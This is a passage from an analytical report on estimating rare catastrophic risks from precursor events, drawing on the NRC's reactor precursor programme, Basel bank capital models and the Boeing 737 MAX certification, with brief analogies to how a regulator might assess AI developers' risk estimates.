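
Over 1,000 reactor-years, the plants lose power 100 times. Once, the generator is out of order and the core is damaged, which adds 1 to the sum. The other 99 times, the generator works, but the analysts count a 1% chance that it would have failed, which adds 0.01 each time, or 0.99 in total. The generator is also out of order for a total of ten years, and the chance of losing power during that time adds about 1 more. The sum is about 3, although the core is damaged only once.

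Minarick and Kukielka acknowledged that their estimate might be too high by up to a factor of three for reasons of this kind. The NRC's reactor licensing office thought the excess could be much larger. The office proposed splitting each precursor into the part that had happened and the part that might have followed, but this method is unbiased only if analysts choose the split before seeing the events. The advisory committee judged that none of the alternatives was clearly right.

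Statisticians later proposed several other formulas. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares three of them with the simple sum, using events from 1990 to 1993. The comparison shows how far the estimates differ, but the case that any of them is biased rests only on theory, because nobody knows the true frequency. Anyone who used AI precursors to estimate the rate of catastrophes would face the same choice of formulas, and a developer would have a reason to prefer the one that gives the lowest estimate.

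### The fall after Three Mile Island

The programme found 58 precursors for 1980 and 1981, about as many per year as before, but the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, one-fourteenth of Sattison's figure for the 1970s.

Most of the fall comes from three events. Three Mile Island counted as 1, the Browns Ferry fire as 0.39 and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California as 0.25. Together they contributed 1.64/432, or 3.8 × 10⁻³, to the study's upper estimate of 4.5 × 10⁻³. Without them, that estimate would have been about 7 × 10⁻⁴ and would have fallen about fourfold, to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

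Some of the decrease was surely real, because plants had improved their equipment and training after the accident. But the analysts had also begun to give partial credit for an emergency method of cooling the core that the first study had largely ignored. The foreword to the second study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984), calls the conclusion tentative. Minogue had already written that nobody could say with much confidence how large the decrease was.

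### What the precursor counts could not settle

Minogue explained that numbers further along the event tree depend more on extrapolation and less on observation. He therefore considered the study's best-known result, the frequency of severe core damage, to be its least reliable. The same reasoning would apply to any decomposed risk model.

The count of precursors thus came from events, but the severity of each came mostly from a model. The precursor estimate and a plant's risk study may agree because both models give the same wrong probability to a late step in an accident. In its 2008 description, the NRC claims only that the programme provides a "partial check" on the main accident scenarios in risk studies.

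Minogue put more trust in two other uses: ranking events and finding accidents that the risk studies had missed. He thought the failure at Rancho Seco, which overcooled the reactor, arguably belonged to a class of accident that no risk study had covered. Basin and colleagues add that an unpublished risk study of the Oyster Creek plant did not include a loss of cooling water that had happened there in 1979.

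Changes in the models also make the later results hard to compare. From the 1992 events onwards, operators reviewed the analyses before publication. The analyses for 1992 and 1993 also gave credit for equipment and procedures that operators had recently added and the basic models did not include. Operators had an incentive to point these out, although Sattison does not say their comments caused the change. The number of precursors fell from 27 in 1992 to 16 in 1993. Sattison warns against reading overall trends in risk from such figures, because selection rules and models changed too often.

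Crediting the extra equipment may well have been right, since a pump that the model leaves out can still cool a reactor. But operators benefit from finding equipment that lowers the risk estimate, and they have little reason to look for hazards the model omits. The NRC now gives operators 60 days to comment on its analysis of any event with an estimated chance of core damage of at least one in ten thousand, and its own staff make the final decision.

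### The Mitigating Systems Performance Index

Since 2006 the NRC has used another measure that combines observed failures with modelled weights. The Mitigating Systems Performance Index covers five kinds of safety system at each plant, including emergency power and backup cooling. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, sets out the rules in a guideline called NEI 99-02. Operators record how often the equipment fails and how long it is out of service over three years. In simplified form, the index for one system is

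$$\text{MSPI}=\sum_i B_i\,(x_i-b_i),\qquad B_i=\frac{F\,v_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the measured rate of failure or unavailability for item $i$, and $b_i$ is a fixed baseline. The coefficient $B_i$ measures how much the frequency of core damage rises as $x_i$ rises. It comes from the plant's risk model, in which $F$ is the total frequency of core damage, $v_i$ is the share of that frequency involving the item's failure, and $p_i$ is the item's modelled probability of failure.

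Suppose a plant's model gives a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, a diesel generator's failure is involved in 10% of that, and its modelled chance of failure is 2%. The coefficient is then 10⁻⁴. If the baseline is also 2% and the measured rate rises to 3.5%, the index rises by 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. That exceeds the 10⁻⁶ limit for green, the best rating, so the plant can expect more inspection.

If the operator's model had put the generator's share at 5%, the same failures would have raised the index by only 0.75 × 10⁻⁶, and the plant would have stayed green. An operator could record every failure honestly and still improve its rating by lowering the coefficient. An AI developer could do something similar with a conditional probability that nobody scores.

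To check the coefficients, the NRC compared results from a group of pilot plants with those from its own models before it adopted the index. Operators must document how they derived their coefficients, and they had to address the main criticisms from outside reviews of their risk models. Inspectors can compare the recorded failures with the plant's logs. The checks have to continue because operators may change the coefficients when they revise their models. The NRC still used the index as one of its regular indicators in 2025.

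### A regulator with its own models

Both schemes depend on the NRC being able to calculate the numbers itself. By 1994 it had 75 models covering more than 100 reactors, and its analysts have since improved them by visiting each plant's risk staff. When an operator says a fault hardly mattered, the NRC can check by running the event through its own model.

Inspectors also check the precursor counts. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for the year. Nine came from the 165 reports operators filed. The tenth, a failed emergency generator at Waterford, had no event report, and analysts learned of it from an inspection.

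The report also shows that two of the 74 precursors the programme found from 2015 to 2024, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the calculated risk. An AI developer could similarly forecast the yearly number of precursors very well and still be badly wrong about the few that contribute most to the risk.

There have been far too few meltdowns to score either the NRC's models or the operators' models. The two sets of models draw on much of the same data and could share the same mistakes. But the NRC's models give it a second estimate from people who don't profit when it is low. The NRC can also insist on its own conditional probabilities where it doesn't trust an operator's.

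An AI regulator would find this harder to copy. A reactor runs for decades with much the same pumps and valves, so a risk model of it stays useful for years. A developer may change its AI model and filters several times a year, and the regulator's staff would need enough access to keep up with those changes. Without that access, the regulator would have to take both the precursor counts and the later probabilities from the developer.

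## Bank capital models: default rates and losses after default

Banking regulators have accepted both kinds of number from banks since 2007. International rules known as Basel II let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, meaning how much of their lending they must fund with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital and can lend more. One of the main estimates in these models can be checked against events fairly often and another much less often, which makes bank capital the closest large-scale parallel to the scheme for AI developers.

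### Two ways to halve an expected loss

For each loan, a bank estimates the probability of default (PD), which is the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank then never recovers, and the exposure at default (EAD) is the amount owed at that point. Multiplying them gives the expected loss:

$$\text{expected loss}=\text{PD}\times\text{LGD}\times\text{EAD}.$$

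A €100 million loan with a probability of default (PD) of 2% and a loss given default (LGD) of 40% has an expected loss of €0.8 million. If the bank states an LGD of 20% instead, the expected loss falls to €0.4 million. The default forecast is still 2%, so a regulator that scored that forecast against defaults would give the bank the same score either way.

Capital is there to cover losses beyond the expected ones. For a loan to a company, the Basel formula is

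$$K=\text{EAD}\times\text{LGD}\times\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{PD})+\sqrt{R}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right)-\text{PD}\right]\times m,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $m$ adjusts for the length of the loan. The first term in the brackets is the share of similar borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. For a PD of 2%, that share is 19%. With a loan of two and a half years, the formula gives these results:

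| Stated PD | Stated LGD | Expected loss | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | €0.8 million | €8.2 million |
| 1% | 40% | €0.4 million | €6.6 million |
| 2% | 20% | €0.4 million | €4.1 million |

Halving the probability of default (PD) cuts the bank's required capital by a fifth, while halving the loss given default (LGD) cuts it by half. The bank therefore gains more by understating the LGD, which is harder to check.

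The remaining symbol, $R$, measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. Regulators set it at between 12% and 24% for most companies. If a bank could claim that its borrowers default independently, $R$ would be zero, the two terms in the brackets would cancel, and the bank would need no capital for the loan. An AI developer that multiplies separately measured failure rates for its safeguards is similarly claiming that the safeguards fail independently.

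### How soon events would expose each number

A bank with 1,000 loans like this one should see about 20 defaults a year. If defaults were independent, the count would almost never exceed 40, but a recession hurts many borrowers at once. With the value of $R$ that the formula uses, a bank whose 2% estimate is exactly right would still see more than 40 defaults about one year in eight. Precursors in AI could cluster in the same way, for example after somebody publishes a method of getting past a filter.

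Supervisors knew about this problem before the rules took effect. A working group of the Basel Committee, which writes the rules, wrote *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005). The paper warned that tests will reject sound models if they assume defaults are independent. Tests that allow for correlation catch only fairly obvious errors. The group concluded that statistical tests alone could not validate a bank's PDs, even with the five years of data that the rules required.

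LGDs are even harder to test. Suppose half of the defaulted loans lose 80% of their value and the rest lose nothing, so the true LGD is 40%. The average over 20 defaults would usually fall between about 22% and 58%, so 20 defaults would usually be just enough to reject a claimed LGD of 20%. If the loans were much safer, with a PD of 0.1%, the bank would need 20 years to collect 20 defaults. The working group thought reviewing how a bank arrives at its LGDs might be more useful than testing them statistically.

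A bank's estimate of loss given default (LGD) can't be fully scored until the bank has finished recovering what it can from the defaulted loan. This often takes many years, according to *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021). In the paper's German loan records, about a third of defaulted loans had no loss figure. The banks supplied the other figures, and they have some freedom over when to record a loss. When the European Central Bank reviewed the books of 25 German banks in 2013, the banks had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on company loans. A regulator that scored LGD estimates against early loss figures would have used figures that were too low.

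### Default forecasts against default rates

The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) compared banks' estimates of probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD) with outcomes, using data from 35 large banks on their lending to households and small firms. Averaged across the banks, PDs matched default rates reasonably well, and LGDs matched actual losses less closely. Individual banks' estimates were often much further from their outcomes than these averages suggest. Banking Day's *BIS at a loss as PDs, LGDs and LVRs diverge* reports that most banks' PDs were on average higher than their default rates, and that PDs were closest to outcomes for credit cards.

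Loss rates varied much more than default rates, which would make LGD estimates match outcomes less closely even if every bank reported honestly. The weaker match for LGDs therefore doesn't show that banks understated them. The study did find that some estimates of exposure at default had no empirical support, and that some banks had used data on one kind of loan to justify estimates for an unrelated kind.

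More recent data show a similar pattern for PDs. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, used reports that EU banks filed between 2017 and 2024 on loans to small and medium-sized companies. Stated PDs were on average 1.5 times the default rates. Some excess is normal in good years, because PDs should reflect a long-run average. But a cautious bank's capital cannot absorb another bank's losses, and at the tenth percentile of banks the stated PD was only about half the default rate.

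Casellina and colleagues then tested each rating grade, a group of borrowers to whom a bank assigns the same PD. Under the standard test, which treats defaults as independent, 16.7% of the lending was in grades with PDs that were too low. When the researchers allowed for defaults that cluster and persist from year to year, the figure fell to about 3%. Many of the PDs that failed the standard test were probably sound but were tested in a bad year, while the more lenient test will miss some PDs that are too low. A regulator scoring AI precursors would also have to choose between a stricter and a more lenient test, with far fewer companies and a much shorter record.

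Even on the stricter test, raising the PDs that failed would have lowered the banks' main capital ratio by only about 0.1 percentage points. The share of lending with PDs that failed shrank in recent years, which Casellina and colleagues attribute to better data and larger safety margins. Their tests cover only PDs, so they don't show whether LGDs improved as well.

### German loans from 2008 to 2012

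Banks appear to have underestimated defaults by much more in an earlier period. Behn and colleagues examined 237,985 yearly loan records from 45 German banks that had moved to the model-based approach. The banks' average estimated probability of default (PD) was 1.76%, but 2.59% of the loans defaulted within a year. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the gap at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The default rate was above the estimated PD in all five years, although the German economy was recovering for most of that time. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

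The same banks also estimated PDs for loans covered by models that supervisors had not yet approved, but these estimates didn't affect their capital requirements. The average PD for these loans was 2.62% and the default rate was 2.17%, so the banks slightly overestimated the risk of default.

These might have been different kinds of borrower. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from two banks in the same year, where one bank's PD affected its capital requirement and the other's did not. Since a PD describes the firm and not the loan, the two banks should have given similar figures, but the PDs that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower.

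Banks understated even the estimate that could be checked against events, much as the earlier algebra predicts, which is a warning for an AI regulator hoping to trust similar numbers. Supervisors approved each of the German banks' models, and the banks had to validate them every year and adjust any that disagreed with the outcomes, but no scoring rule applied. Supervisors also examined hundreds of models one at a time, so they had fewer defaults per test than the researchers had.

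### Strategic reporting or scarce data

Several of Behn and colleagues' results suggest that banks' errors were related to what they stood to gain. There should have been little such relationship if the banks were honest but short of data. Banks with less spare capital, which gain most from a lower capital requirement, gave the same firm a lower probability of default in the same year than better-capitalised banks did. Banks that earned a larger share of their income from lending also gave lower probabilities.

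Banks' PDs underestimated defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more for loans issued in the year after the rules began than for loans issued the year before. The difference was not significant for loans outside the model-based approach. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with understated PDs, an average of 8.8% against 7.9%, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier. However, the researchers had to infer the interest rates from other records, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

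A small reduction in a loan's estimated probability of default (PD) saves the most capital when the PD is already low. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, the average PD was 0.06% but the default rate was 0.53%. In the quarter with the highest PDs, the default rate was only 1.2 times the average PD. This result is more ambiguous, because honest mistakes would produce some of this pattern by putting loans whose risk a model happened to miss in the lowest group. When the researchers grouped firms by their average PD across banks, understatement was only about 7% greater for the safer firms.

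Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud, and they can't rule out a more innocent explanation for the low PDs. Several banks may assess the same firm, and the one whose model is most optimistic may offer the best terms and win the loan. The PDs for the loans it makes will then be too low, even if no bank deliberately lowered its estimates. AI developers could have a similar problem, since a developer is more likely to release an AI model when its risk estimate happens to be too low. A regulator would then see understated risks among released models even if every developer was honest.

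Weaker evidence suggests that banks may shift their optimism to the numbers that are harder to check. Basel II's model-based approach had a foundation version, in which banks estimated only the PD and regulators supplied the LGD, and an advanced version, in which banks estimated both, along with the exposure at default. From 2010 to 2012, banks' PDs were closer to actual default rates under the advanced version, where they could also adjust other numbers. But loans under the advanced version also tended to have lower capital requirements and higher losses. This is what we'd expect if banks reported the testable number more honestly and understated the others. The comparison covers 232,787 loan records, but it is mostly descriptive, and the differences tended to lose statistical significance once the researchers controlled for the firm and the bank.

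Beyer and Kund, in *Severity over quantity*, an ECB working paper, cite a study by Plosser and Santos that compared American banks' assessments of the same shared loans and also found signs that banks exploit their freedom. But Beyer and Kund's own evidence points more towards poor data. They studied 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 after which the supervisor raised the bank's capital requirement until it fixed its model. The severity of the faults that inspectors found explained the size of these increases, but the number of faults did not. The severe faults mostly involved rules on how banks handle their models' input data.

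A bank has little reason to correct bad data that make its loans look safe. The sample is also not random, because inspections usually begin when a bank asks for approval of a new or changed model. The two explanations probably reinforce each other, because scarce or messy data leave room for several defensible estimates, and a bank that profits from a low estimate has a reason to choose it.

A supervisor can act without deciding between them. If a bank's PDs look too low, the ECB can order it to multiply them by some factor until it repairs the model. The add-ons in Beyer and Kund's sample required tens of billions of euros in extra capital, while the ECB's fines up to the end of 2020 came to €44.3 million. An add-on is easier to impose than a fine of the same size because the bank keeps the extra capital and the supervisor only has to show that the estimate is too low.

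### Numbers that banks may no longer choose

Regulators have responded mainly by limiting the estimates rather than trying to score them better. Under the foundation approach, they have set the LGD themselves from the start. In the invented case, the rule would set the LGD of an unsecured loan to an ordinary company at 40%, and the bank could not enter 20%.

The final version of the Basel III rules, agreed in 2017, goes further. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) explains that many people had lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios during the financial crisis, and that a key aim was to reduce excessive variation in how banks measured risk. Where banks may still estimate LGDs, they now face minimum values, which the Basel Committee's *CRE32 IRB approach* sets out alongside the values for the foundation approach:

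| Loan to an ordinary company | LGD that regulators set | Lowest LGD a bank may estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsecured | 40% | 25% |
| Fully secured by property | 20% | 10% |
| Fully secured by other physical assets | 25% | 15% |
| Fully secured by financial assets | 0% | 0% |

A minimum value only partly corrects an understated number. If the true LGD is 40% and the bank claims 20%, the 25% minimum raises the required capital from €4.1 million to €5.1 million, but the true LGD would require €8.2 million. The 0.05% minimum for PD corrects even less. In the safest quarter of the German loans, the average stated PD was only about a ninth of the default rate, yet at 0.06% it was already above the minimum.

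Banks multiply each loan by a risk weight, add up the results, and must normally hold capital of at least 8% of the sum. The final rules also set an overall minimum, known as the output floor. The sum from a bank's own models can't be less than 72.5% of the sum under the standard approach, in which regulators set the weights. If the standard approach gives €10 billion and the bank's models give €6 billion, the floor raises the bank's figure to €7.25 billion and its required capital from €480 million to €580 million. Lowering any of its estimates further would not reduce the bank's required capital.

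Finally, the rules ban some estimates outright. Banks can no longer use their own models for shares they own. KPMG (2017) reports that banks also lose the advanced approach for loans to other financial institutions and to companies with revenues above €500 million, so they may estimate the PD but must use the regulators' LGD. This removes the estimate that is least tested against actual events. But big companies seldom default, so their PD is hard to test too. Behn and colleagues quote Jens Weidmann, then head of Germany's central bank, making this point about low-default portfolios in 2014.

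### What the limits cost

A fixed capital charge ignores differences in risk between loans. Under the first Basel rules, from 1988, a loan to a company needed the same capital however risky the company was. Critics soon pointed out that this rewarded banks for lending to riskier companies, which paid more interest. Under the model-based formula, a €100 million loan with an LGD of 40% needs €2.1 million of capital if the PD is 0.1% and €8.2 million if it is 2%. A flat charge of €8 million is close to the formula's result for the second loan but nearly four times its result for the first.

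The final rules bring back some of this problem. A bank that recovers 80% of its defaulted loans to large companies has to hold the same capital as one that recovers 60%. The output floor treats an honest bank with unusually safe loans just like a bank that has understated its risks. Where the floor applies, a bank also has less reason to spend money on better models. That may be a loss, since Beyer and Kund cite research linking heavier use of internal models to better data and disclosure. They also cite a warning that banks required to assess risk in the same way might all make the same mistake.

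Behn and colleagues doubt that models supplied by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would change their lending to suit those models. They favour simpler rules with less discretion, but they don't try to measure whether the added safety is worth the lost precision. They also found that banks that adopted the model-based approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not, which may be a benefit of that approach.

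Governments have been slow to put the final rules into effect. The original timetable phased in the output floor from 50% in 2022 to 72.5% in 2027, according to KPMG. In March 2020 the Basel Committee postponed the rules' start to January 2023, the date on its *CRE30 IRB approach*. The EU's version has applied only since January 2025. The law firm Ashurst lists the output floor, the minimum inputs and the narrower scope for internal models among the EU version's main changes. Casellina and colleagues' data end in 2024, so the improvement they found in PDs came before those changes took effect.

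PwC reports that the UK's final rules give companies without a credit rating a risk weight of 65% if the bank judges them relatively safe and 135% if it does not, unlike the rules in the EU and the US. A €100 million loan to such a company therefore requires €5.2 million or €10.8 million of capital, which restores some sensitivity to risk. The rules also bring a bank's own judgement back into the standard approach, which is used to calculate the output floor. For a large British bank whose corporate borrowers are mostly safe, the 65% weight may determine whether the floor raises its capital requirement.

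## The Boeing 737 MAX: an assumed safeguard that failed

Bank regulators have dealt with doubtful estimates partly by supplying the numbers themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had similarly issued guidance on how quickly aircraft makers could assume a crew would respond to a fault in the flight controls, and Boeing relied on that assumption when it designed the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people.

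### From a faulty sensor to a crash

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

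For MCAS to cause a crash, a sensor or some other part had to fail, MCAS had to push the nose down when it shouldn't, and the crew had to fail to correct it. The sensor fault was the precursor and the crew was the safeguard. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) quotes a Boeing official telling American Airlines pilots that the software and the "trained pilot are part of the system".

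In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined three flights on which a faulty sensor set off MCAS. The first was the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the one that crashed. Its crew switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. On the next flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few activations, which they countered only in part. On the third flight, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, the captain began to counter the first activation about 12 seconds after it started. That crew also switched off the motor, but the aircraft was still pulling nose-down. Flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on, and MCAS then put the aircraft into a dive.

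### How the severity class set the permitted failure rate

Aviation rules allow a failure to happen more often if its effects are mild. The rule that KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, reproduces puts this in words. A failure that would prevent a safe landing must be "extremely improbable", and one that makes the aircraft harder to fly must be "improbable". Engineers usually translate the words into rates:

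| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious harm to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it, with only some extra work. An uncorrected activation can destroy the aircraft, so this assumption made the permitted rate 10,000 times higher than if Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic.

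It also reduced the protection that Boeing had to build in. The House committee notes that the rating was too low to require a backup such as a second sensor. The Indonesian report, as quoted by AirInsight, similarly found that a "major" rating did not oblige Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. An AI developer could similarly assume that its monitor works and then build a weaker filter.

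### What Boeing assumed and what it tested

Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed one second to recognise such a fault and three to react to it. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models.

The evidence for the four-second reaction time was poor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by American and foreign regulators, found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times and noted that pilots in past accidents had sometimes taken much longer.

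Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the flights that crashed, that sensor also made the control column shake loudly and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. John Cox, a former airline pilot and accident investigator, told Congress that a crew would face about seven simultaneous failures (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020).

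Boeing had therefore estimated the wrong conditional probability. It considered how pilots would respond to a moving stabiliser alone, but in the accidents they also faced a cockpit full of alarms. Yudkowsky warned of this error in staged estimates. The accidents also involved a shared-cause failure, because one bad sensor both created the danger and made the safeguard less likely to work.

Even the simpler tests suggested that some pilots might respond too slowly. In November 2012 a Boeing engineer reported that one test pilot, helped by good teamwork, had dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds, while another had taken more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow and raise the severity class. Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing repeated in six internal documents that a response slower than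 ten seconds would be catastrophic.

The 2012 test doesn't match the accidents closely. Its pilots were flying a tightening turn instead of climbing after take-off, and they were testing an earlier version of the software. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the stabiliser further. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same severity class but did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures.

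Boeing engineers also asked about a faulty sensor and about repeated activation. Participants in a June 2016 meeting concluded that neither required a redesign. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation. But after the Lion Air crash, investigators found in a simulator that two activations were enough to make the control column too heavy to move if the crew did nothing to counter them.

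### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover if a faulty sensor pushed the nose down. FlightGlobal (2019) reports that the order did not mention MCAS. On 3 December FAA staff completed a risk estimate using the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. They predicted that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over 30 years, killing more than 2,900 people.

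The FAA assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If it simply multiplied the number of dangerous activations by this 1%, it expected about 1,500 of them, or 50 a year. The predicted number of crashes would then rise in proportion to the share of crews that fail.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the chance of a second crash in the period when it happened. The House committee counts 387 aircraft in service by March 2019, nearly 150 of them delivered after the Lion Air crash. If activations are spread evenly over the fleet's life, the aircraft in service should have had about 1.2 activations between the two crashes.

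| Crews that fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash between October 2018 and March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 1% |
| 10% | 150 | 11% |
| 50% | 750 | 45% |

By this calculation, the Ethiopian crash favoured a failure rate of 50% over one of 1% by about 38 to 1. The FAA already had a hint of a high failure rate in December, because one of the two Lion Air crews had failed. Those crews had flown before the FAA's order. The order might have helped later crews, but nobody had measured whether it did.

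Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA in August 2019, said the agency had used the estimate to decide how quickly Boeing must fix MCAS, and would never have accepted more accidents without acting. His defence is partly reasonable, since the FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and never planned to leave the fleet unchanged for 30 years. But the 1% made it look safer to keep flying in the meantime. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's, but this agreement provides little reassurance if both analyses made the same assumption about crews.

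A later review, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), found that the FAA's handbook gave no explicit guidance on how to allow for uncertainty in the results when making decisions. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes very precise results that rested on subjective judgements. If the FAA had given the crews' failure rate as a range from 1% to 50%, its forecast would have been 15 to 750 crashes.

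### What scoring would have caught

A regulator could have scored the first step of the chain. These sensors have a long record of failures, because ground equipment and birds often hit them. The House committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted. These reports don't directly give the rate of falsely high readings, but an airline regulator could collect that rate too.

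However, an accurate forecast of sensor faults would not have revealed the problem. If each aircraft flies about 3,000 hours a year, the FAA's estimate implies one dangerous activation in roughly 290,000 flight hours. That rate is well within the limit for a major failure but about 3,500 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Even if 99% of crews recovered, the crash rate would be about 35 times the catastrophic limit.

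The MAX flew passengers for 17 months before its first fatal accident in October 2018, but those months provided little evidence about how a crew would handle this combination of alarms, so there was almost no record of crews' responses to score. A good precursor score might even have made the rest of the assessment look more trustworthy.

A realistic simulator test could have supplied some of the missing evidence. As with staged attacks, showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 trials, but exposing a very bad safeguard would take far fewer. If half of all crews fail, a test of five crews has a 97% chance of including at least one failure. Adding more pilots to Boeing's original test, which left out the alarms, would only have measured more precisely how pilots respond without them. AI developers could test their safeguards in a simulator-style test too, as long as it includes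 whatever else would go wrong at the same time.

Pilots in such a simulator test would also expect trouble, which would make the safeguard look better than it is, so a failure would still be a serious warning. Cox told Congress about informal tests in which European and North American pilots also let the aircraft get dangerously fast. This evidence is anecdotal, but it counts against the idea that only badly trained crews would fail.

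### Mistaken assumptions and withheld information

Much of the evidence suggests that Boeing made an honest mistake about how pilots would respond, and that a manufacturer with no intent to deceive could have submitted the same safety assessment. Boeing's assumptions followed FAA guidance, and its engineers discussed the dangers and persuaded themselves that crews would cope. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reviewed its work and found no breach of the rules. The FAA reached the same conclusion in a draft report that it never finished.

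But Boeing had reasons to prefer a mild rating. It wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly with little extra training, and a more serious rating could have meant more equipment and scrutiny. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the joint review found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to approve designs on its behalf. The review also found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and that they knew too little about MCAS.

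Boeing also did not update its certification plans to describe the expanded MCAS, and the joint review concluded that the company had not adequately briefed regulators (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). Neither Boeing nor the House committee could find any record of anyone telling the FAA about the ten-second test, although at least four of the FAA-authorised employees had handled or received documents that mentioned it.

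The committee's report, which its Democratic staff wrote, says Boeing "chose not to share" the result. That is a stronger claim than the report's evidence supports. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme said they hadn't known about the test, and the chief engineer hadn't known that MCAS used a single sensor. The people who knew the result may have thought it too unimportant to pass on.

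In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the conditions in which MCAS could operate, which affected the training that pilots received. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him. Boeing's admission doesn't show that it knowingly gave a false figure for how fast crews would respond.

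The NTSB's report criticised the assessment process, which manufacturers were still using for other aircraft, but did not settle who was to blame. In an NTSB press release, the agency's chairman said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would, but that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

### New assumptions about pilots

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The most important would require manufacturers to consider every alarm that might accompany a fault before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. If pilots might not respond correctly, manufacturers should change the design, the procedures or the training. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

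Dickson told Congress that manufacturers must now support their assumptions about reaction times with evidence and account for cockpit conditions. The FAA also planned to consider the full range of pilots around the world and to use data from its own tests with crews. These commitments were for future projects, and in 2023 an industry working group was still analysing how to carry out the recommendations, according to GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023).

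For the MAX itself, the FAA relied less on the crew. The FAA's summary of its review (2022) lists among the safety issues MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser. The new software compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose is too high, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome MCAS. Boeing produced new fault trees and a new safety assessment in August 2020, which an expert panel accepted, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The FAA let the aircraft return to service that November, with simulator training for its pilots.

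Congress passed a law in December 2020 to strengthen the FAA's direct oversight of manufacturers. The law also required the National Academies review of the FAA's risk method, and the agency has since drafted a new handbook.

In August 2024 the FAA revised its system-safety rule for large aircraft, largely to align it with European rules. The revised rule explicitly bans designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and it tightens the limits on hidden faults. The ban would rule out a design like the original MCAS only if the manufacturer classified the failure as catastrophic, and that classification still depends on how the manufacturer assumes the crew will respond.

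## Asking outsiders for the estimates that cannot be scored

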